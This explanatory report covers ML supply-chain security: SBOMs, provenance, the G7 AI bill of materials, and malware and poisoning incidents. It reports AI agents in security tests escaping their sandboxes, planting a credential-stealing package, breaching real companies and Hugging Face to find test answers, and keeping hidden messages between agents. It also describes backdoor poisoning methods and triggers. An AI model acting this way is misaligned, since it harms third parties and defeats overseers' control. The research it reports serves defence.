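# Provenance, scanning and audit evidence for machine-learning models: why regulators and enterprise buyers ask for it

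## What a machine-learning model is built from and what buyers ask to see

A machine-learning model is software that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to flag fraud, and hospitals use them to read scans. Many companies now use large language models, which generate text, for customer service and programming. Few of these organisations build the whole model themselves. They take data from one supplier and a half-finished model from another, use code that volunteers maintain, and rent computing time from a cloud company. All of this, together with the hardware and any outside services, makes up the model supply chain. Regulators and corporate buyers have begun to ask for proof that its parts are what their suppliers claim, and that nobody has tampered with them on the way.

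### One model from data to update

Take an invented case. An insurer wants a model that reads incoming claims letters and sends each one to the right department.

The work starts with data. The insurer has an archive of letters and may buy or collect more. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, lists web scraping, sensors and crowdsourcing among the usual sources. The team removes errors and duplicates, then freezes a numbered version of the dataset so that it can later tell which data a model was trained on. Somebody also has to label the letters, for example as car accidents or floods, and contractors often do this job. Plexal, a British innovation company, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre warn in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that outsourced labelling can hide where training data came from and how good it is.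 Mistakes in the data are hard to trace once a model has been trained on them.

The insurer will almost certainly start with a base model, which another organisation has already trained on a huge amount of general text, rather than train one from scratch. It downloads the base model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. A model that anyone may download and run is called an open-weight model. The publisher could be a large laboratory, a university, or an unknown account that has uploaded a modified copy. The insurer then trains the base model further on its own labelled letters, which is called fine-tuning. For this it rents processors from a cloud provider and installs open-source libraries such as PyTorch, which bring in further packages, often automatically.

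Training produces one or more files of weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Saving a model to a file is called serialisation. Some file formats can also carry code that runs when someone loads the file, and attackers have exploited this. Before release, the model must pass a check that, according to the survey, combines automated performance tests with a manual review. The approved version goes into the model registry, where the insurer lists and stores the versions it has accepted. A careful team stores the data version, training settings and code with the model, partly so the team can go back to an older version if the new one performs badly.

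The team then deploys the model and monitors it. The letters change, perhaps because the insurer starts selling a new kind of policy, and accuracy falls. The team fine-tunes the model again, or the publisher of the base model releases a better one, and the process repeats with new material from outside.

MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, is the set of practices and tools used to build, store, deploy, monitor and update a model. *Towards Secure MLOps* adopts Tim Mucci and Cole Stryker's definition of it as "an assembly line for building and running machine learning models". The idea borrows from DevOps, which automates the handover between the people who write software and the people who run it. MLOps is attractive because it is fast, but it has a security drawback because one connected system now holds the data and the models and provides the route into live use.

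Many organisations skip most of these steps and send their data to another company's model over the internet. If the insurer did this, it would never hold the model file. It would know the model only by its name and price list, and the provider could retrain the model without the insurer seeing what had changed. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre surveyed 18 people at 13 organisations and found that 78% of respondents had only limited or partial sight of their own AI supply chain, and that 28% of the organisations had changed vendors over trust or compliance. The survey was small and all the respondents were about to attend a workshop on the subject, so the figures illustrate the problem but are not a reliable measure of how common it is.

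### Why a model is harder to check than a program

Ordinary software begins as source code, which people can read. A reviewer who suspects a payroll program of copying salaries to an outside address can search for the line that does it. A model has source code too, but that code mostly describes how to multiply numbers and looks much the same for a harmless model and a sabotaged one. A model's behaviour comes from its weights. A mid-sized language model might have seven billion of them, which at two bytes each fill a file of about 14 gigabytes, and no single number corresponds to "flood" or "car". Researchers can recover some of what groups of weights do, but nobody can review a weights file line by line. Organisations that adopt a ready-made model therefore, as Plexal and the Oxford centre put it, "inherit model behaviour without full understanding or control".

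Retraining a model seldom lets an outsider verify the vendor's file either. With ordinary software, an outsider who has the source code can often compile it again and check that the result matches the shipped file byte for byte. A match shows that nobody added anything between the source and the product. Training, however, usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. Even when engineers fix both, the results can differ because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the sum. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of processor cores working in parallel do not always finish in the same order, and over millions of training steps the tiny differences compound into a different file.

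Engineers can make two training runs produce identical results if they keep the same hardware and software and accept slower training. Few do, so a mismatch between two runs does not show whether anyone tampered with the model. A buyer who wanted to repeat the training would also need the full training data and a budget to match the original. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model does not help much either, because ordinary fine-tuning can alter nearly every weight. Buyers therefore have to rely on evidence recorded during development and on later tests.

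### The three kinds of evidence

Provenance records show where a model or dataset came from, who changed it and how. For the insurer's model, they would list the base model and its publisher, the dataset version, the fine-tuning code and the person or system that ran it. They would also include a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one bit changes. A supplier can put these facts into an attestation, a signed statement about how it made or checked a file. It can also supply a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components. A software bill of materials is usually called an SBOM, and an AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets.

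The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that an author's signature on such a record gives assurance about who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the record was accurate and complete when signed, a question CISA leaves out of scope.

Scans and tests examine what is in the model file and how the model behaves. Model scanning automatically inspects the file for harmful code or other signs of tampering. Testing runs the model on ordinary letters and on letters written to confuse it. A buyer who has the file can do both without the supplier's cooperation, which is an advantage over provenance records. But a clean result covers only what the tester thought to look for, and a model can still contain a hidden backdoor, which is behaviour that appears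 only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Audit records let a third party check whether the supplier followed the practices it claims. The insurer might have to show who approved version 12, which tests that person saw, who could write to the training data that month, and what happened when monitoring raised an alarm. These records cover people and procedures and contain no direct information about the weights. Their value depends a good deal on timing. A log that a system wrote automatically at the moment of approval is stronger evidence than a spreadsheet that a manager filled in the week before the audit.

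### The precedent in ordinary software

All of these demands began outside machine learning. Their recent history in software includes the SolarWinds espionage operation, a US executive order on cybersecurity, and then a bug in Log4j, a free logging tool.

*Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how intruders tampered with Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organisations used to manage their networks. The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, entered the company's systems as early as January 2019 and first inserted harmless test code. From February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that went into Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. Once installed, the code lay dormant for about two weeks,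 then collected information and contacted the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

The customers had followed standard security advice by installing the vendor's updates. Checking that the file came from SolarWinds would not have helped them, because the tampering happened inside the company, before the product shipped.

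President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, partly in response to the SolarWinds compromise, according to GAO. The order, published as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021), told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on secure software supply chains. Section 4(e) lists what the guidance had to cover, including all three kinds of evidence. Suppliers were to keep accurate data on the origin of code and components, run automated checks for vulnerabilities, and show purchasers the results on request. They were also to audit their controls regularly, attest that they followed secure development practices, and provide an SBOM for each product. The order does not mention machine-learning models, but the same requirements would apply to them with few changes.

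The order also gave the Department of Commerce 60 days to define what an SBOM must contain at the least. On 12 July 2021 the US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) appeared, the first official answer. It set seven data fields for every component:

- the supplier's name
- the component's name
- its version
- any other unique identifiers
- its dependency relationship, meaning which software includes it
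- the author of the SBOM data
- a timestamp

The department also asked for machine-readable formats, so that buyers can search thousands of lists at once. It asked for practices such as issuing a new SBOM with each release and stating what the SBOM's author does not know.

The seven fields on this list identify components so that a buyer can look them up in databases of known flaws. They do not include a hash, so they cannot show that somebody altered a file. An SBOM for Orion would have correctly named SolarWinds as the supplier, and even a hash would have matched, because the company itself built the tampered version. The Department of Commerce acknowledged that SBOMs alone would not solve the many problems of software supply chains.

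The problem that an SBOM does address arose five months later. Log4j is a free Java component that records what a system is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of other packages. In late November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a flaw, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, that let an attacker take broad control of a machine. The flaw was unintentional and came from a feature that volunteers had accepted in 2013 without seeing the danger. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first review by a body that the executive order had created, found that defenders lost time because no list existed of where Log4j was in use. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The organisations that coped best already knew where they had Log4j. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer,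 but it was surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted.

CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced the 2021 SBOM elements on 29 July 2026. The new version adds a hash for each component, the algorithm used to compute it, the author's signature and the component's licence. It also calls for authors to list indirect dependencies, while the old version covered only top-level ones. CISA applies the elements to AI software but adds no fields for it, and it allows authors to leave out files that contain no code, which on a plain reading could include a file of weights. An SBOM that follows the 2026 elements might therefore list every library used with the insurer's model but omit the model itself.

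### Law, standard, guidance and contract

A request for evidence can rest on very different authority, and people who sell compliance products do not always keep the differences clear.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | What a supplier risks by ignoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Everyone within its scope | Fines or exclusion from the market | The EU Cyber Resilience Act, under which makers of products with digital elements must include an SBOM in their technical documentation |
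| Harmonised standard | Nobody directly | Losing the simplest way to show compliance | A European standard that the EU's Official Journal cites |
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody | No penalty, though customers may object | CISA's 2026 minimum elements |
| Contract term | The parties who signed | Damages or a lost customer | A clause that entitles the buyer to a current SBOM on request |

Unlike the others, the harmonised standard carries a legal presumption: a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may choose another method, but it must then show that it complies. The presumption applies only if the standard is cited in the Official Journal, so draft standards and international standards that the EU has not cited do not provide it.

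Guidance can become binding on a supplier through a contract. Similarly, Executive Order 14028 applied to federal agencies and affected software companies mainly because they wanted to sell to those agencies. For some years, two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget required agencies to collect attestations of secure development from their software suppliers, but the office withdrew both in January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), each agency now sets its own policy based on its own view of the risk. The standard attestation form is still available, and agencies may still write SBOM clauses into their contracts. A supplier that sells to several agencies now has to check what each one requires.

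## How models and the pipelines that build them have been compromised

Most of the known harm in the model supply chain comes from ordinary malware. Criminals have hidden password stealers in model repositories and Python packages, and they have taken over badly configured servers to mine cryptocurrency. Tampering with a model's weights or training data would be much harder to detect, but nearly all the public evidence of it comes from laboratory experiments. In 2026, models belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside companies during security tests.

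### Model files that run code

Suppose a data scientist at the insurer downloads a letter-sorting model from a hub and loads it with one line of Python. If the file uses pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, that line may give a stranger control of the computer. A pickle file holds instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and one kind of instruction calls a function by name. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands. Those commands run with the same access as the person who loaded the file, which on a training machine often includes the training data and the passwords to cloud accounts. The model can still sort letters correctly afterwards, so the data scientist may not notice the attack.

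PyTorch's own model files contain pickle data. Newer formats such as SafeTensors store only weights, not executable instructions, but pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in about 45% of them. About 21% of the models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. These pickle-only models were downloaded more than 400 million times a month, and over 500 of them came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. A company that banned pickle would lose access to many reputable models.

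The security firm JFrog drew wide attention to the problem in February 2024, when it reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One opened a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer contact the attacker's and accept commands from it. Firewalls often miss this because they mainly block incoming connections. The model contacted an address on a South Korean research network, and JFrog thought the uploader might have been a researcher.

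Later searches have found similar files at a low rate. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, loaded and ran 145,000 models in isolation and recorded what each one did to the operating system. All had gone online between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those they tested there. They describe only two as real-world malware. One was a reverse shell that had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out. Most of the other 39 were probably tests or demonstrations, though all 39 did something harmful when loaded.

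Ali and Case also cite an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. The two teams used different methods, so the higher rate in 2026 does not show that the problem is growing. Neither count measures how many people loaded a malicious file or what they lost. Well-documented losses from malicious weights files are hard to find, even though the technique is simple and several common scanners missed some of the 41.

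### Imitated and hijacked names

An attacker who cannot get into a trusted publisher's account can copy the publisher's name instead. In spring 2026 OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter, and somebody put a fake version on Hugging Face. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), the fake topped the site's list of popular repositories and reached 244,000 downloads. The harmful part was a script that came with the model and installed a program that stole credentials from Windows computers. A check of the weights alone would have missed it. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which republished the findings of the security firm HiddenLayer, reported that the malware also tried to avoid running on machines set up to analyse it.

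MEXC points out that nobody knows how many of those 244,000 downloads led to an infection, and automated tools account for some of the traffic on any hub. The case still shows that a familiar name gives little protection. As CipherWatch explains, anyone can open a Hugging Face account with any display name, and the site's rankings helped the fake spread.

Attackers can also take over a publisher's real name. When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, someone else may be able to register the same name, and any system that still fetches "publisher/model" will receive whatever the new owner uploads. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in September 2025 by taking over abandoned names and getting its own code to run inside Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which still offered models under those names. If the insurer had recorded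 a hash of the version it approved, the replacement file would not have matched it.

An attacker can also replace the files in a repository, without any change of name, by using a stolen access token that has write access. Access tokens are long passwords that programs use to log in. People regularly publish them by accident in code they share, and AI agents used some in the Hugging Face intrusion described below.

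### Compromised code libraries

Criminals have had more documented success attacking the libraries around a model than attacking the model file itself. A machine-learning team installs dozens of packages, mostly from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and each can run code on the team's machines.

An early case involved PyTorch's nightly build, an unfinished version for people who want to test the latest changes. One of its components, torchtriton, existed only on PyTorch's own download server until somebody registered the same name on PyPI. Python's standard installer preferred the public copy, so Linux users who installed the nightly build between 25 and 30 December 2022 received a package that copied files from their computers, including the SSH keys that let people log in to other machines. The person responsible later described it as security research, but the package had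 taken real users' private data. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

On 24 March 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program call language models from many companies in the same way, so it often runs next to the access keys for all of them. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers explain that they used Trivy, a security scanner, as an automatic check in their build process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the developers believe this is how the intruders got the project's publishing credentials. By their account, the intruders then skipped the normal release process and uploaded straight to PyPI.

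The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the package with that source would have exposed the attack. The developers later checked a series of earlier releases this way, comparing each published file with the matching version of the code. The same check would have been much less useful against the SolarWinds attackers, who inserted their code into the company's own build.

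The malware searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords, secrets stored in the machine's settings, and access to Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware ran even if the victim never used LiteLLM after installing it. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, found that the malware also spread through Kubernetes clusters. When users reported the attack on the project's public page, somebody closed the report and hundreds of automated accounts flooded the discussion.

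A bug in the attackers' code made it start new copies of itself until the computer crashed. According to the security company Trend Micro, these crashes led to the discovery of the attack.

It is unclear how long the packages were available. The LiteLLM developers say about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert to the English health service, says PyPI blocked them at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. The developers tell anyone who installed LiteLLM up to 16:00 to check. A company working out whether it was exposed should use the longest window, because checking a few extra installations takes little work.

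Anyone who installed the package that day without specifying a version could have received the malware. So could anyone using an AI agent framework that installs LiteLLM automatically, even if they had never heard of it. The insurer might well have been in that position, and a bill of materials that listed indirect dependencies would have shown whether it was. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the image fixes the version of each dependency.

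LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen, but it did not name any victims or say how many there were. PyPI Stats (2026), a site that tracks package downloads, reports that LiteLLM normally gets millions of downloads a day. It attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which it also links to the compromise of Trivy and other security tools. The number of victims could be large, but there is no good public estimate.

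An AI model created another malicious package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machine was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test. The made-up company's setup guide named a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude opened an account, registered the name and uploaded a package designed to steal credentials. As in the PyTorch case, the weakness was a package name that an organisation relied on but had never registered publicly.

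The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed and ran it in that time. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude took that company's credentials and used them to get into its database. Anthropic learned of the incident only in July, when its staff searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. They found break-ins at three organisations in all, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them.

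Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty test setup. In September 2026 it revised that judgement and called Claude's behaviour reckless, after its researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking in the reruns until the evidence was unambiguous. A company whose machines automatically install unknown packages from PyPI is exposed whether the attacker is a thief or a confused AI model.

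### Exposed servers

MLOps tools often give anyone who can reach them the access of a trusted colleague. Ray, an open-source program that spreads training jobs over many machines, accepts jobs without a password, and a job can contain any code. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, intended it for closed networks, but many users left it open to the internet.

In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been using servers that ran Anyscale's Ray software without a password for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency at the victims' expense and collected database passwords and access tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anyscale did not accept that the missing password was a flaw, and the public vulnerability database marked the entry as disputed. Some scanning tools therefore did not flag it, so a supplier could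 have shown a customer a clean scan of a server that anyone could control. Oligo reported a second wave in November 2025, in which hijacked servers searched for others to infect.

ShadowRay caused repeated losses, mostly through stolen computing time and credentials. Attackers with that access could also have changed training data or swapped a finished model for another, but there is no public evidence that they did. Cryptocurrency mining earns money immediately, whereas a sabotaged fraud-detection model is useful only to someone with a particular victim in mind.

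### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the largest model hub. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traces the break-in to a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and this one used two weaknesses in the processing software to run its own code on one of the machines. The intruder then took over the machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell from the pattern of activity that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack, but it did not know whose system it was.

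OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible, and in August it published a full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models, running as many separate agents, were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 began to look for the answers elsewhere.

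The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install approved software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI runs internally. They left messages for each other in it, then exploited its flaws to send requests to the internet. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the store in early July after an outage, and the agents were soon using it again.

On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed publicly, all with write access. The next day agents broke into the processing machines, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several Hugging Face clusters. They collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and code repositories. On 13 July they obtained OpenAI's Artifactory signing key and forged administrator credentials with it, which shows that a valid signature proves only that somebody had the key. OpenAI's monitoring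 raised an alert on 19 July, more than a week after the first break-in at Hugging Face.

The damage to customers appears small. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software packages were clean. According to an excerpt in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to concern ExploitGym and a related test. The agents were looking for answers to a test, not trying to alter models. A criminal with the same access might have tampered with models, and the hub's users would have been relying on Hugging Face to notice.

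Hugging Face could describe the damage because it had kept logs. Its staff used an AI model to sort more than 17,000 recorded actions and rebuilt the sequence of events from them. Commercial models refused the job because the logs were full of attack commands, so the staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Without the logs, the company would have had little basis for telling customers that their files were untouched. In May 2024 it had disclosed an earlier breach, in which an intruder might have read some of the secrets that customers stored on the platform.

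### Poisoned data and models

An attacker can try to poison a model's training data by planting documents where a developer's web scraper will collect them, hoping that the trained model learns a behaviour the attacker chose. The documents need not contain any code, and the trained model is an ordinary file of weights, so a scan for harmful code finds nothing.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training text would be an enormous amount to write and plant. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training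 text for each weight, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the training data, and one that shrank as the dataset grew.

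| Weights in the model | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The team measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They compared each model's output on 300 test passages with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 in perplexity already meant visibly worse text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 points. The largest model was still vulnerable, although it had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This may be because larger models also learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

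Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the insurer does. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples, so a large fine-tuning set does not protect against one dishonest labelling contractor.

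The figure of 250 documents calls for caution. The main experiment produced gibberish, which is among the easiest behaviours to plant. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The team did not check whether their backdoors would survive the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic also noted that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set at all, since anyone who could guarantee one poisoned web page could make it longer. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training set. If that is roughly right, inserting 250 documents would not be very difficult.

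A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a backdoor survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change what it did at any time.

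The most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which an attacker could use without sending the victim anything. Given 32 tries at each request containing such a path, the largest model ran the harmful command at least once for 92.7% of requests, the middle model for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. A trigger made of rare symbols succeeded for only 10.5% of requests, even with the largest model. The poison worked best when it stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, so it would be hard to filter out.

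The two experiments are hard to compare because Hu and colleagues measured poison as a share of the training text. Their 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, some 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier experiment. But the researchers trained only one model for each setting at these lower rates, and all their models were much smaller than leading commercial ones.

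Weights can also be changed after training. In another demonstration, in July 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the original publisher's name, EleutherAI, with one letter missing.

There seems to be no well-documented case of an outsider poisoning a commercial language model's data and causing a loss. Poisoning may be rare because stealing passwords is easier and pays sooner, but it may also have gone unnoticed. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

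## Bills of materials for AI systems

CISA's general SBOM elements include no fields made for AI models. On 12 May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a separate list that does, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which sets out what a fuller record should contain. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's agency, ANSSI, credits its Italian and German counterparts, ACN and BSI, with negotiating the G7 list. Agencies from Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States also issued it, in collaboration with the European Commission.

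The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group offers the list as voluntary guidance, writing that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. The group outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), then worked on the details from August 2025 to February 2026. It expects to revise the list as the technology changes.

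### The G7 list, cluster by cluster

The working group names 50 pieces of information, which it calls elements, and sorts them into seven clusters.

The ten metadata elements describe the record itself: who wrote it, when, with which tool and in which data format, plus the author's signature. Software can fill in nearly all of these. The generation context, meaning the stage at which the author made the record, is awkward because its definition comes from ordinary software. There, a record dates from before or after the build, the step that turns source code into a program that runs. The closest equivalent for a model is training. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry association SAFECode, recommends making a record after preparing the data, during training, at deployment, and whenever the model, its data or its software changes. Someone who has only a downloaded model can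 still make a record from its published description, but that record will contain only what the publisher chose to disclose.

The system cluster has nine elements about the whole product, such as its name, version, components and intended use. One covers data flow, including any outside services that receive the data. Another covers data usage, usually through a link to documentation on whether the provider uses customers' inputs to improve its model. An insurer would want to know both before sending medical letters through the system. Suppliers of simple products can provide this information easily, but it is harder for a product built from AI agents, which may choose different tools for each task.

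The models cluster is the largest, with 13 elements for each model, including the producer, version, identifiers, licence and a hash of the model file. A supplier that holds the file can compute the hash in seconds. A supplier that reaches the model through another company's service has no file to hash, and Ngo notes that for closed models outsiders may learn little more than the vendor's name and a version. The model description element covers capabilities, known limitations and lineage (which earlier model this one came from). Lineage is probably the most useful entry in the record when something goes wrong, but the working group did not give it its own element. The remaining elements cover the model's architecture, its inputs and outputs, and how the producer trained it.

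Ten elements describe datasets, and they are the hardest to fill. A frozen archive of claims letters is easy to hash, but a shared folder that staff add to every day has no single version to hash. The provenance element covers where the data came from, how it was collected, and who cleaned and labelled it. A supplier that fine-tunes someone else's model can provide this for its own data, but usually not for the text used to train the base model. The sensitivity element records whether the data is personal, copyrighted or related to national security, but there is no agreed set of labels. Examples for the statistical properties element include the mean, variance and skewness, which make sense for a table of claim amounts but less sense for a collection of letters.

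The infrastructure cluster has two elements, a list of the software needed to run the system and a link to a hardware bill of materials if one exists. A supplier that rents processors from a cloud company may not have one.

Four elements describe security: the controls in place, any certifications, a link to the producer's published security contact file, and a link to known vulnerabilities. The controls element is open-ended. Its examples range from encryption and physical locks to filters on what a chatbot may say, so two suppliers with the same protections could write very different entries.

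The last cluster, key performance indicators, consists of security metrics, such as how well the model resists manipulation, and operational figures, such as uptime and response time. Uptime changes every day and has little to do with what a system is made of, so it would fit better in a service contract.

The working group also considered an element recording how much a system decides on its own, which would help a buyer judge the damage a compromised agent could do. It left the element out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules.

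### How the list fits the general SBOM elements

The G7 elements add to an ordinary SBOM, so a complete record also needs the general elements for each software library. CISA and its partners set 17 general elements in July, nine about the record and eight about each component. The G7 metadata cluster includes the nine record elements with almost identical definitions. For AI systems, CISA refers readers to the G7 document.

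The two lists differ on producers and dependencies. CISA wants exactly one producer for each component, whereas the G7 list allows several for a model, so a record can name both the company that trained the base model and the company that fine-tuned it. The definitions of a dependency differ more seriously. For CISA, one component depends on another if it needs the other to operate. The G7 definition also covers a component that is "largely derived from" another. A fully fine-tuned model runs without the base model's file, so the base model is a dependency under the G7 definition but not on a plain reading of CISA's. A supplier that wants to trace a tampered base model should follow the G7 definition.

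CISA is more helpful on missing information. It tells authors to state whether a missing value is unknown or withheld, and it lets a customer treat the record as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent a model

Most suppliers write their bills of materials in one of two formats. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. Both originally covered ordinary software and later added models and datasets.

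A CycloneDX file lists components, and a model is listed as a component whose type marks it as a machine-learning model. Its entry has a name, a version, a licence and a package URL, a standard address that can point to one exact version in a Hugging Face repository. The entry can also hold a model card, a structured description with fields for the architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. Model cards began as documents for people to read, and CycloneDX lets programs search the same information.

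SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, divides its fields into profiles. The AI profile has 20 fields for models, five of them required, and the Dataset profile has 18, six of them required. Models and datasets have separate entries, and a relationship between them can record that a model was trained on a dataset, so one dataset entry can serve every model trained on it. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers chose these fields. They considered 103 candidates over 82 meetings and made a field compulsory only if most real projects would already have the information. This rule makes SPDX records easier to produce, but it also allows a valid record to contain very little.

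Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped to write the SPDX fields, call CycloneDX a credible alternative. They report that organisations tend to choose SPDX to track licences and origins, and CycloneDX to manage vulnerabilities. Either format would work for the example below.

### A worked example

Suppose the insurer buys its model instead of building one. Larkfield, a fictional supplier, sells insurers a product called ClaimSorter. To make it, Larkfield downloaded Tarn-7B, a fictional open-weight model from Tarn Labs, and fine-tuned it on labelled claims letters. The table shows some entries from Larkfield's record for ClaimSorter 3.2, with the hashes shortened.

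| Element | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| SBOM author | Larkfield |
| SBOM timestamp | 14 September 2026 |
| SBOM generation context | After training, before release |
| System name and version | ClaimSorter 3.2 |
| Intended application area | Insurance: sends incoming claims letters to the right department |
| Model name and version | claims-router 12 |
| Model producer | Tarn Labs (base model); Larkfield (fine-tuning) |
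| Model hash value and algorithm | 9f2c…e41a, SHA-256 |
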